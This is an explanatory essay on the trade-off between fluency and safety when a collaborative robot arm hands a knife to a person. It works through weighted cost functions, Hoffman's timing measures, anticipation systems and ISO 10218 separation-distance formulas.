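# Safety and fluency in human-robot collaboration as a problem of value alignment

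## The problem: a robot that must be quick and keep a knife away from a face

A collaborative robot, usually an arm, shares a workspace with a person during a task and moves while people are within its reach. It holds a part while the person fastens it, carries one end of a load, or passes tools across a bench. Its users want it to be quick and well timed. Researchers use the word fluency for how well the actions of person and robot mesh in time. Users also want the robot to keep hazards away from whoever is beside it, and a motion that serves one aim can easily harm the other.

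When a robot hands someone an object, the conflict between speed and safety plays out in a few seconds. *Object Handovers* (2020), a review of the robotics research on the subject, gives the example of a knife, which is safer and more socially acceptable to offer handle first than blade first. The grip determines only how the knife is presented, so the robot still has to plan a path for its arm through the space around the person's head.

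### Two paths for one knife

A robot arm can bring a knife to a seated person by two paths. The direct path takes 2.0 seconds and carries the blade within 0.15 m of the person's face. The detour takes 3.2 seconds and keeps the blade at least 0.60 m away. Both end with the handle in front of the person's hand, and neither touches anyone if the person sits still. On the direct path, though, leaning forward just 0.15 m to look at something could bring the person's face to the blade. The detour adds 1.2 seconds per handover, or ten minutes over a shift of 500 handovers.

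To make a machine choose, roboticists usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements, and all five have a plain meaning here:

- The states are the situations that can arise: the arm's joint angles, where the person's face and hand are, what the gripper holds.
- The actions are the commands open to the robot, such as a small movement of each joint over the next fraction of a second.
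- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. The person's movements enter here, since the arm does not control them.
- The reward is a number that the robot receives after each step.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. For a task of three seconds it can simply be 1.

A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected total reward. Ding describes its appeal as letting the designer specify the outcome and leave the robot to learn the behaviour. Whether the robot learns the right behaviour therefore depends on whether the designer has specified the right outcome.

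### A price on proximity

The simplest way to put both demands into one number is to add them up. Control engineers tend to work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the robot should make this as small as possible:

cost = time + λ × exposure

Time is in seconds. Exposure is how far the blade's closest distance to the face, d, falls short of a 0.50 m margin. It equals 0.50 − d, or zero when d is larger than 0.50. The direct path has an exposure of 0.35 m and the detour has none. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of seconds that each metre of exposure counts as.

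The direct path therefore has a cost of 2.0 + 0.35λ, and the detour has a cost of 3.2. The detour has the lower cost only if 0.35λ is greater than 1.2, which means λ must be greater than about 3.4. If the designer puts a weight w on time, λ must be greater than about 3.4w, so doubling w from 1 to 2 doubles the threshold to about 6.9.

| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
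| Closest distance to the face | 0.15 m | at least 0.60 m |
| Exposure | 0.35 m | 0 |
| Cost at λ = 2 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Cost at λ = 5 | 3.75 | 3.20 |
| Cost at λ = 5, time counted double | 5.75 | 6.40 |

The last two rows show the problem. A designer sets λ = 5, and the arm takes the detour. Months later, a production engineer who wants a faster line doubles the weight on time. The safety term is unchanged, but the blade now passes 15 cm from a face, because a large enough weight on time can always outweigh a penalty on proximity.

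(The formula scores a whole path, while an MDP gives rewards step by step. The two fit together if the state also records the closest distance so far, and each step costs its own duration plus λ times any new shortfall. With γ = 1 the steps add up to the same total.)

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed weights of this kind in deep learning. They argue that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it sets only a rate of exchange and the resulting level of safety depends on the training. Engineers therefore have to find an acceptable value by trial and error. In one task they replicate, which required half of a network's parameters to be zero, the search took seven full training runs. Coefficients also transfer poorly from one problem to another. In the handover, if clutter on the table added one second to the detour,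 the threshold would rise from 3.4 to about 6.3, and a λ of 5 would no longer protect the person.

Their mathematical objection is less obvious. Some good compromises are never chosen, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the arm had a third path, which took 2.8 seconds and passed 0.325 m from the face, for an exposure of 0.175. It beats the direct path only if λ is above about 4.6 and the detour only if λ is below about 2.3, so no λ selects it. Yet a designer who asked for the quickest path that stays at least 0.30 m away would get this one. Minimizing a weighted sum finds only options on the outer, convex edge of the trade-off, and the sensible option may not be there.

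The clearest evidence of how badly such sums go wrong in practice comes from self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores that published reward functions would give a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven gave the crash the higher score. For all nine, Knox and colleagues then worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. In every case that rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk driver of 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real road standards do not apply, and these were research prototypes. Still, competent people wrote them, and the eight teams that described their design process had all tuned their rewards by trial and error.

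Setting λ to 1,000 makes the detour score higher under any plausible weight on time, but it can also make the arm far too slow. A person may well hold out a hand 0.40 m from their face, so that every possible handover has some exposure, and the arm would then have to take ten extra seconds to gain a single centimetre. Knox and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a learner facing a heavy collision penalty may settle on never moving. They suggest starting the penalty low and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. This helps with training, but the designer still has to determine the true value.

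Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty in a weighted sum may be the better tool for a soft preference. They object to using one when a requirement is non-negotiable. Distance from a face seems to be both a soft preference and a non-negotiable requirement. Few people would care much whether a knife passes at 0.60 m or 0.70 m, but many would refuse 0.15 m at any speed.

### Why the weight is a question of values

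*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) defines the value alignment problem as ensuring that the objectives of intelligent systems match those of their human users, and describes it as central to the design of collaborative robots. For a robot working beside people, this includes matching how they weigh speed against risk, which λ represents in the handover.

Engineers can measure how long the detour takes, how often people lean forward and how deep a cut would be, but measurement cannot establish how many seconds a smaller chance of a cut is worth. A designer who sets λ = 3 has decided that keeping the blade from going 35 cm inside the margin is worth a delay of 1.05 seconds but not 1.2. Hardly anyone has an opinion that precise, and the designer probably did not realize they were expressing one.

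Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, attribute much of the problem to this gap. People write objectives based on how they expect the robot to behave, and those expectations can be wrong. Our designer may have assumed that any reasonable arm would stay well away from faces, and thought of λ as a minor refinement.

A surgical nurse who passes blades all day and a visitor to the factory will also want different clearances. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) worked with robots on household and grocery-checkout tasks, including moving knives near people. They found preferences about motion hard to write down in advance because these can vary with the user, the task and the place. Their planner with hand-coded preferences averaged 0.44 on a ranking score where 1 is a perfect match with expert ratings,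 and a planner that learned from users' corrections scored higher. They wrote the hand-coded rules themselves, so a programmer who spent longer on them might have narrowed the gap.

The formula does not account for the knife. Exposure measures only distance, so a spoon on the direct path gets the same 0.35 m as a blade. Knox and colleagues list missing attributes among their warning signs, because a reward function cannot reward or penalize an outcome it leaves out. Adding a term for sharpness would cover the knife but not hot soup. There is no obvious end to such semantic hazards, which depend on what an object is and how people use it.

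The definitions of alignment also disagree about whose values count. Fisac and colleagues speak of users. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) speaks of keeping autonomous systems in line with human values in general. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call a robot misaligned when its behaviour violates the values of stakeholders or society, even if the user meant well. The difference matters on a factory floor, because the manager who set the robot's task may count as its user while the knife is near somebody else's face. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) observes that most earlier alignment work assumes a human supervisor who watches a robot and can interrupt it, but the person in the chair has little chance to object in two seconds.

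### Exploration, alignment, collaboration

By 2023 roboticists had written a lot about how robots can learn without accidents, infer what people want, and work alongside them. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how these topics fit together as three stages.

In safe exploration, a robot learns about a new environment without doing damage in the process. Trial and error suits this poorly because a robot that learns without a model of consequences cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried it or something similar, which is unacceptable when the action could injure someone's face. Gu and colleagues point out drawbacks in the existing remedies. Some need a safe starting policy, which can limit how well the robot performs, others need a very accurate model of the robot,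 and constant human supervision takes too much labour.

Safety value alignment is the stage that concerns λ. Gu and colleagues frame it as the question of "how to create robots that behave safely and align with the human's intentions?" The robot needs a signal of how safe its behaviour is, in the form of a cost, a reward or a label. Sensors can supply part of this signal by detecting collisions, but people have to supply the rest, such as that 0.15 m was too close for this person. Current methods assume that the people giving this feedback understand the dangers.

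Safe collaboration covers the joint work itself, including handovers. Gu and colleagues found limited evidence for it. Learned handover policies sometimes failed to generalize to new positions, and one study of collaborative packaging relied on a heavily engineered reward and did not test its policy on a real robot.

In their account, the stages are connected by information that flows both ways. The person corrects the robot, and the robot explains its decisions, asks questions, or hesitates visibly when it is unsure. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a perspective article with no algorithm and no experiment. The stages are also too neatly ordered for a robot holding a knife. An arm that explores near a person already needs some limit on how close it can come, so alignment cannot wait until exploration is over. Gu and colleagues say that when people disagree, the robot must learn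 to strike a balance between them, and they list this among the open challenges.

### Six ways to handle the trade-off

Researchers have tried six main ways to improve on a simple weighted sum. Work on fluency measures waiting and timing between the partners to find out what the 1.2 seconds are worth to the pair. Fixed limits remove distance, speed and force from the trade-off. *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), which covers passing tools to someone who is not looking, limits the arm's speed towards the person according to distance and caps the energy of any contact. Safety budgets keep exposure as a separate cost in the MDP and require its expected total to stay under a stated amount. Safety filters check each action that a learned policy proposes and replace or alter the unsafe ones. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) presents a benchmark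 built around such a filter. Preference learning estimates each person's own balance from corrections, choices or behaviour. Semantic methods try to judge whether an object needs to be kept far from people at all, based on what it is and how people use it.

These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether safety slows the task overall, or whether a person who feels safe works faster and makes up the 1.2 seconds. The second is whether a limit must hold at every handover or only on average over many. The third is who may set the balance between safety and speed: the designer, the employer, a standards body, or the person in the chair.

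## The case for fluency: timing, waiting and anticipation

Researchers who judge robots by fluency argue that a robot's own speed is a poor guide to how well it works with someone, and that designers should measure how its actions fit around the person's. For example, an arm that takes 3.2 seconds to deliver a knife causes no delay if the handle arrives just as the person reaches for it, while a faster arm that takes 2.0 seconds is little help if it starts moving five seconds after the person needed the knife.

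Much of this work goes back to the roboticist Guy Hoffman. In *Ensemble*, Hoffman (2007) wanted to overcome the "stop-and-go rigidity" of most human-robot interaction at the time, in which one partner typically finished an action before the other began. If he is right, the cost formula for the handover is wrong to penalize the detour for 3.2 seconds of arm movement, because the person loses only the seconds they spend waiting.

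### Four measures of time

Hoffman proposed four measures that anyone can compute from a recording of the task. Suppose the task lasts T seconds in total and an observer notes when each partner is active:

- human idle time = seconds in which the person does nothing ÷ T
- robot idle time = seconds in which the robot does nothing ÷ T
- concurrent activity = seconds in which both are active ÷ T
- functional delay = (start of one partner's action − end of the other partner's preceding action), added up over every switch between them, ÷ T

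*Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses all four measures as percentages of task time, while other researchers report them in seconds. Functional delay can be negative. If the robot starts to reach two seconds before the person finishes, the delay for that switch is −2 seconds, which means the robot anticipated the person.

The first three measures are closely related. At any moment both partners are active, or only the person, or only the robot, or neither. It follows that

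human idle time + robot idle time + concurrent activity = 1 + concurrent inactivity

where concurrent inactivity is the share of the task in which both do nothing. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, in *MAD-TN*, proposed this as a measure in its own right, and called it the worst case for efficiency.

A robot can therefore improve some of its scores by being slow. If it moves slowly while the person works, its idle time falls and concurrent activity rises, although nobody is better off. *Grip-that-there* (2021), a study of ways to divide work between a person and a robot, found more concurrent activity in a task that required closer coordination, where more waiting would be expected. The suggested explanation was that the robot took longer over each action than the person did, which left less room for overlap in the task that needed less coordination.

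Isaacson and colleagues wanted to calculate such measures directly from a plan. Their model is a temporal network, a set of time points with limits on the gaps between them. For instance, the start and end of picking up an object might have to be 0.5 to 3 seconds apart. They group actions into sub-tasks that one partner can do alone, and add a link wherever one partner's sub-task has to wait for the other's, as when a person must seal a box before the robot can deliver it.

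The model also led to a measure called resource delay, which is the time between when a partner is ready to use an object and when it becomes available. The value is positive if the partner had to wait and negative if the object was available before the partner was ready.

Resource delay turns out to matter for the knife. Take the moment the person finishes the previous step and is ready for the knife as time zero:

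| Path | Arm sets off | Functional delay | Person waits | Waiting over 500 handovers | Closest distance to the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | when the person is ready | 0 s | 2.0 s | 16 min 40 s | 0.15 m |
| Detour | when the person is ready | 0 s | 3.2 s | 26 min 40 s | at least 0.60 m |
| Detour | 1.2 s earlier | −1.2 s | 2.0 s | 16 min 40 s | at least 0.60 m |
| Detour | 3.2 s earlier | −3.2 s | 0 s | 0 | at least 0.60 m |
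| Direct | 2.0 s earlier | −2.0 s | 0 s | 0 | 0.15 m |

The detour adds 1.2 seconds of waiting if the arm sets off when the person is ready, and none if it sets off 1.2 seconds earlier. Functional delay is the same in the first two rows because it is measured only until the robot starts to move. Resource delay differs between them because here it equals the time the person spends waiting.

If the formula counts waiting instead of time, and the arm starts early enough to avoid any wait on either path, the direct path has a penalty of 0.35λ and the detour has none. Any λ above zero then selects the detour, whereas the original formula required λ to be greater than about 3.4. A designer who could rely on the arm to anticipate would therefore hardly need to decide how many seconds a metre of exposure is worth, and this is the fluency approach's best argument on safety.

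### Measures for larger teams

The four measures suit two partners who share a workspace and handle separate objects. In *Fluent Coordination in Proximate Human Robot Teaming*, Matsumoto and Riek point out that the measures fit less well when two partners carry a load together or when a team has more than two members.

Di Matteo, Capponi and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity assessment in multi-human multi-robot manufacturing teams*, analysed what goes wrong in a larger team. In their example, two people and two robots assemble a skateboard in 101 seconds, compared with 233 seconds for one person alone. These figures are calculated from standard task times and don't allow for errors or delays. Each person is idle for 20 seconds, each robot for 8, and all four are active together for 73. These add up to 101 seconds, so the four are never all idle at once.

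In this example both people do the same work, so an average describes them well. Di Matteo and colleagues warn that in a more mixed team an average can hide who waits, and they recommend reporting each member's idle time separately. A robot that passes knives to two benches could keep its average delay low while making the same person wait every time.

They also recommend measuring concurrent activity within subgroups, because full overlap becomes harder to achieve as a team grows, and they adjust the speed gain for team size. The four together are 2.31 times as fast as one person, but the revised formula divides this by the number of people plus the number of robots, with each number weighted by that group's share of the sub-tasks. People do 12 of the 20 sub-tasks, so the result is about 1.15. The weighting matters a lot here, since dividing by all four members would give 0.58, a loss instead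 of a modest gain.

### Which delays people notice

A measure of timing is useful for value alignment only if it tracks something people care about. The *Final Report Summary* of Hoffman's European research project, published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, credits him with being the first to show that objective measures of team timing are related to how people perceive a robotic teammate.

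His fuller test came in 2019, and *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. People watched online videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns to handle objects in a shared workspace, then rated how fluent the pair seemed. Functional delay correlated most strongly with the ratings. Human idle time also correlated significantly, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not.

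A robot arm that slows down near people, by creeping past someone's shoulder or stopping until they move, changes its own idle time and the amount of overlap. Viewers did not seem to mind either change, but they noticed when the robot was late to take its turn. On this evidence, a designer can make the arm as cautious as necessary while the person is busy with something else, and should worry about slowness only when it makes the next action late.

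According to Weiss and colleagues, Hoffman's viewers gave higher ratings when the person was idle for longer, and he speculated that they saw the pauses as a chance to rest. Weiss and colleagues later summarize the same finding as no effect, however, so its direction is uncertain. The viewers were also watching a video and did not have to wait themselves. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people who sorted materials with a robot found the work more fluent when both moved at once than when they took turns, which the study attributed mainly to less human idle time.

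The ratings come from a questionnaire of mixed quality. Hoffman's scale has eight statements, including that the team worked fluently together, that the robot was uncooperative, and that it was committed to the team's success. HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, an independent review, found that the scale meets six of thirteen quality criteria, or 46 percent. Hoffman reported the scale's reliability, meaning how consistently people answer items that should measure the same thing, and tested its validity. But the reviewers found no factor analysis, which would have checked whether the eight answers reflect one underlying impression or several. They also judged that the statements do not capture fluency as Hoffman defined it. An average over all eight may therefore mix opinions about timing with opinions about the robot's character.

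Newer scales are designed to separate such things. *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (Lin, Dinner and colleagues, 2025) measures rapport between people and robots with two factors, connection and coordination. But rapport is broader than fluency, and the paper mainly concerns service and companion robots.

Weiss and colleagues repeated Hoffman's test with a real robot. They filmed a person working with Sawyer, an industrial arm, in sets of three videos. Each set varied one aspect of the timing, except that concurrent activity and concurrent inactivity changed together. Between 49 and 53 online viewers rated each set on Hoffman's eight statements. The researchers analysed the ratings using Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means that the ratings are ten times as probable if the videos made a difference as if they did not.

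Most of Hoffman's pattern did not reappear:

| Measure | Range across the three videos | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 73% to 86% of the task | None on seven statements. The person seemed more important when less idle |
| Functional delay | −5% to 8% | Very weak. An early robot seemed to contribute more to fluency |
| Robot idle time | 44% to 53% | Weak. The team seemed more fluent when the robot was busier |
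| Concurrent activity and inactivity | 28% to 49% active, 5% to 3% inactive | Strong on team fluency (Bayes factor 18.5), none on the other statements |
| Resource delay | 6% to 24% | Weak. The team seemed more fluent with less delay |

Five sets of videos and eight statements gave 40 comparisons, only one of which passed the usual threshold for strong evidence. Weiss and colleagues attribute that result to concurrent inactivity, which they had expected to matter. Their videos do not really support this explanation, because concurrent inactivity changed by less than two percentage points while concurrent activity changed by more than twenty. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

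The missing effects do not prove much either, because the person in the first set of videos was idle at least 73 percent of the time, even in the best case. For the handover, the evidence suggests that people prefer a robot that stays busy and arrives on time, but nobody has shown that they would notice a difference of 1.2 seconds.

### How a robot can start early

To start early, a robot must predict when the person will be ready or what they will reach for next. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Collaboration Models for Fluent Operations in Industrial Tasks*, Sayfeld, Peretz and colleagues (2017) describe a system they built at Ben-Gurion University to predict when the person will be ready. A person assembled a tower of Lego bricks, fixing small bricks around large ones. The robot delivered each large brick and refilled its stock between deliveries.

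The system forecast how long the person would take over the current layer:

time left = bricks left × (α × average for all people + β × this person's average + γ × recent pace)

All three terms are times per brick, and recent pace is a weighted average of the last three bricks. The general average lets the robot make a forecast for someone it hasn't worked with before, and the recent pace lets it react when someone slows down or speeds up. The system compared each forecast with the actual time and then adjusted the weights.

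Eighty engineering students built the tower three times, each time with a different way of controlling the robot. In one version, the robot delivered a brick every 70 seconds. In another, it set off when a sensor detected that the person had picked up the thirteenth small brick. In the third, it used the forecast. The forecast cut total assembly time by 14 percent compared with the fixed schedule and 7 percent compared with the sensor. Total idle time, for person and robot together, was 39 percent lower than with the schedule and 60 percent lower than with the sensor.

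However, less idle time did not always mean faster work. The fixed schedule produced 35 percent less idle time than the sensor did, but the students finished no sooner. Adding the two partners' idle time together also makes it impossible to tell which partner benefited. A robot that fills its pauses by restocking bricks lowers the total even if the person waits as long as before.

The knife requires a more exact forecast than the bricks. If a person has 12 seconds of work left, a 10 percent error makes the arm 1.2 seconds early or late, the same amount of time the detour adds. The forecast improves as the person gets closer to finishing, but the arm needs 3.2 seconds' notice to prevent any waiting.

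*Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman, 2022) describes a system that predicts where a person is reaching. The system divides the table into 9,100 cells and simulates the path a hand would follow to each one. It then compares the simulated paths with the hand's actual movement over a short recent window, and keeps only the cells whose paths match closely as possible targets.

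The system also starts from the assumption that people tend to reach for things near them, for objects rather than bare table, and for places they are looking at. Simulating all 9,100 paths with a physics engine would take over 20 minutes, so Felip and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the simulator, with an average error of 1.7 cm. The first prediction then took 10 milliseconds, and later ones took 1 millisecond because the system had stored the paths.

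In the experiment, a person and a robot arm packed 16 cubes into a shared box. In the basic version, the robot began to reach when the person's hand started back from the box. With prediction, it could begin as soon as it was confident the person was going for a different cube. It then chose the cube furthest from anything the person might still want.

| | Basic version | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
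| Task time | 40.7 s | 36.5 s |
| Functional delay | −0.85 s | −2.91 s |
| Human idle time | 2.02 s | 0.97 s |
| Robot idle time | 1.09 s | 0.62 s |

The robot started about two seconds earlier than before, and the person's idle time fell by half. The gain in task time is less certain, because there were only ten runs of each version and the difference of 4.2 seconds is smaller than the 6.7-second spread among the basic runs.

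Eye and head movements may give even earlier warning. Matsumoto and Riek cite one experiment in which people used these cues alone to predict where someone would place an object, with over 80 percent accuracy. In another experiment they cite, a robot that used people's gaze to anticipate their actions worked with them more efficiently than a robot that only reacted.

Suppose that, with an accuracy of 80 percent, the arm in the handover starts early enough in 80 percent of cases and sets off when the person is ready in the rest. The detour then adds an average of 0.24 seconds of waiting instead of 1.2, so λ only has to be greater than about 0.7 for the arm to take it.

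People notice anticipation too. MIT Media Lab's *Symon and The Factory* reports that in a 2007 experiment by Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal with a simulated factory, anticipation significantly changed human idle time, concurrent motion and the robot's response time. Hoffman's *Anticipation in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that in one such study it also made the robot seem more committed to the team.

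In a later experiment, reported in *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people who worked with an anticipating robot thought better of it but, oddly, blamed themselves more. Encouraging self-blame seems unwise when the work involves knives, because a person who assumes that a near miss was their own fault may never report it.

### Perfect timing, 15 centimetres from a face

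The last row of the handover table shows a problem with the whole approach. An arm that takes the direct path and starts 2.0 seconds early keeps nobody waiting, and neither does an arm that takes the detour and starts 3.2 seconds early. None of Hoffman's four measures includes distance, speed or force, so they don't reflect whether a blade passes at 0.15 m or 0.60 m. The detour scores slightly better on robot idle time and concurrent activity, but only because it takes longer, so an equally slow pass in front of the person's eyes would score the same.

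Supporters can reasonably answer that fluency was never meant to be the only score. The 2019 testbed study counted collisions separately, defining one as any moment when person and robot came closer than a set distance. It also noted that rules that prevent collisions may keep a robot idle, so a safer robot can have a worse idle time. Di Matteo and colleagues likewise follow a framework that treats safety and productivity separately. But even with two scores, the designer must decide how much of one to give up for the other, which is the tradeoff λ was meant to set.

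Weiss and colleagues make the bolder claim that fluency itself improves safety, because a worker who is used to a well-timed robot can better anticipate where it will go next. This is plausible, and it would help explain why a jerky, hesitant arm can be unnerving. But they measured no safety outcome in their experiment, and fluency could also make the work less safe. If the arm has passed the knife smoothly 400 times, the person may stop watching it and then lean forward during the next pass.

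Felip and colleagues say that anticipation improved their task "without compromising safety", but they reported no distances, contacts or near misses. Their robot used a soft gripper and handled small cubes. It also still took turns with the person where a collision was most likely, waiting to carry its cube to the box until the person's hand had started back.

Wrong predictions are more serious with a knife. Suppose the arm sets off 1.2 seconds early but the person wants a screwdriver. The arm then needs another 1.2 seconds to go back before it can start again. An early start therefore gains 1.2 seconds when the prediction is right and loses 1.2 seconds when it is wrong, so it saves time on average whenever the prediction is more likely right than wrong. But hardly anyone would accept a prediction barely better than chance as grounds for moving a blade towards someone who is still working.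 Their hands are busy, they may be looking elsewhere, and the clearance of 0.60 m assumes that they sit still.

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) had their robot choose anticipatory actions according to how likely they were to be right and how risky they were relative to the alternatives. For the knife, this means that the required confidence should rise with the harm a mistake could do. If a false start counts as 10 seconds lost, the arm should set off early only when its prediction is at least 89 percent likely to be right. Someone has to choose the 10-second figure, which is as much a value judgement as choosing λ was.

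A robot can also score better on these measures by moving too early. If the arm starts moving 5 seconds before the person is ready, functional delay improves to −5 seconds and the person never waits, but the arm holds a knife in front of them for 1.8 seconds while they finish what they are doing. Of these measures, only resource delay would show this as a fault.

A handover can fail even when the robot arrives at the right time. Matsumoto and Riek describe handovers in which novices gave the robot less physical feedback than experienced users did. The robot sometimes held on to the object after the person expected it to let go, and the handover failed. If the object is a knife, a person who then pulls harder may suddenly pull the blade free.

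A partial solution is to separate the early start from the final approach, much as Felip and colleagues did at the box. The arm could carry the knife most of the way while the person works, stop at a waiting point, and complete the handover only when the person turns and holds out a hand. The person would wait only for the last stretch, and a wrong prediction would leave the blade at the waiting point instead of among their fingers. The forecast can determine only when the arm should reach that point, so its distance from the person has to be chosen on other grounds.

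## The case for fixed limits on distance, speed and force

Safety engineers would choose the waiting point before anyone worked on the timing. In their view, whoever installs a robot should first assess the risks, then set limits on distance, speed and force that make those risks acceptable, and only then try to make the task as quick as those limits allow.

This order restricts what a designer can trade away. With a fixed limit of 0.50 m, the arm would have kept to the detour no matter how much weight the production engineer put on time.

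### What ISO 10218 requires

The main rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the design of the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, which includes the gripper, the program and the objects the robot handles, so a company that installs an arm to pass knives must assess the knives too. The introduction to Part 2 contrasts a hot metal bolt, a small but harmful payload, with a box of paper tissues, a large but harmless one.

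For the same reason, ISO does not use the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2. It holds that engineers can develop and test an application as collaborative, but not a robot by itself. OSHwiki, a workplace safety encyclopedia run by an EU agency, cites an industry definition based on the robot's own power- and force-limiting functions. A robot arm that meets this definition can still be dangerous when it holds a blade.

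Until 2025, the detailed rules for people and robots sharing a space were in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO has now moved most of its requirements into Part 2, which recognizes three collaborative modes:

- In hand-guided control, the person steers the arm directly by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it.
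- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only below set limits on force and pressure.

The older specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, also treated a monitored stop as a separate mode, but Part 2 lists monitored standstill among the general safety functions.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the formulas for separation distance are now in a normative annex, which makes them binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. ISO put the contact limits and the methods for checking them in informative annexes, which offer only guidance.

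In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, says Part 1 now also has a separate class for very weak robots. Their control systems can meet lower reliability requirements, but a weak arm holding a knife would still need a full risk assessment under Part 2.

ISO wrote the standard for industrial workplaces where everyone present is a working adult. Part 2 does not apply to medical uses or household products, and it does not cover hazards from public access. The surgical nurse who passes blades all day is therefore outside its scope, and the factory visitor probably is too.

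### Legal standing in the EU and North America

ISO standards are voluntary, but they can acquire legal weight in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218 that weight on 7 September 2026. Authorities now presume that a machine built to these standards meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standards cover. Umbreit notes that this step had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright question.

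The arrangement will last in its present form only until 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and the Commission's list of standards under the Directive lapses. Both parts will then need to be listed under the Regulation to keep the same effect. In January 2025 the Commission asked for standards to support the Regulation, in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025).

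The Association for Advancing Automation (A3) has adopted both parts as the US national standard R15.06-2025. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), it replaces a 2012 edition. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that A3 added a third part for companies that use robots, because ISO standards do not address them. In *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*, van der Hoeven (2025) reported that the Canadian Standards Association was preparing to publish the same material under the number Z434.

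### Working out the separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stay far enough away that it could come to rest before meeting a person who suddenly moved straight towards it. The required distance is the sum of everything that could close the gap:

distance = person's travel + robot's travel before braking + braking distance + intrusion allowance + position errors

- The person keeps moving while the robot reacts and stops, so their travel is their speed × (reaction time + stopping time).
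- The robot continues at its original speed until its sensors and controller have reacted, so its travel before braking is its speed × reaction time.
- The braking distance is how far the arm moves between the start of braking and standstill.
- The intrusion allowance is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- The position errors cover uncertainty about where the person and the robot actually are.

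Suppose the arm carries the knife at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then stops in 0.2 seconds over 0.05 m. The person approaches at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace that engineers commonly assume when they cannot measure the person's speed.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) | 0.48 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
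| Braking distance | given | 0.05 m |
| **Before allowances** | | **0.58 m** |
| Intrusion allowance | illustrative | 0.10 m |
| Error in the person's position | illustrative | 0.05 m |
| Error in the robot's position | illustrative | 0.01 m |
| **With allowances** | | **0.74 m** |

Most of the distance comes from the person, who covers 0.48 m while the arm moves 0.10 m. Halving the reaction time would shorten the required distance by about 0.10 m. The result also depends heavily on the person's assumed speed. A hand can move faster than a walking body, and at 2.0 m/s the distance before allowances would be 0.70 m.

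The detour keeps the blade at least 0.60 m from the person's face. That distance just satisfies the formula without allowances but fails once they are included, so the arm would have to slow down even on the path that looked safe.

### How close a moving knife can come

A faster arm needs more room because it travels further before it stops. It also takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to approach. If the arm always brakes as hard as in the example, the distances are:

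| Robot speed | Stopping time | Before allowances | With allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 0.04 s | 0.24 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.36 m | 0.52 m |
| 0.50 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.58 m | 0.74 m |
| 1.00 m/s | 0.40 s | 1.10 m | 1.26 m |
| 2.00 m/s | 0.80 s | 2.44 m | 2.60 m |

Part 2 also has a reduced-speed function, with a maximum of 0.25 m/s according to IBF Solutions. At that speed, this arm could work about half a metre from a person.

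But the required distance never reaches zero while the arm is moving. Even at very low speed, the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the person can cover 0.16 m in that time. With the allowances added, the arm must stay still whenever any part of the person is within 0.32 m.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one way to apply such distances. A laser scanner watches two areas, an inner protective field and a warning field around it. The robot stops if someone enters the protective field and runs at normal speed if the warning field is clear. In between, its speed depends on its distance d from the person:

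speed = normal speed × (d − protective boundary) ÷ (warning boundary − protective boundary)

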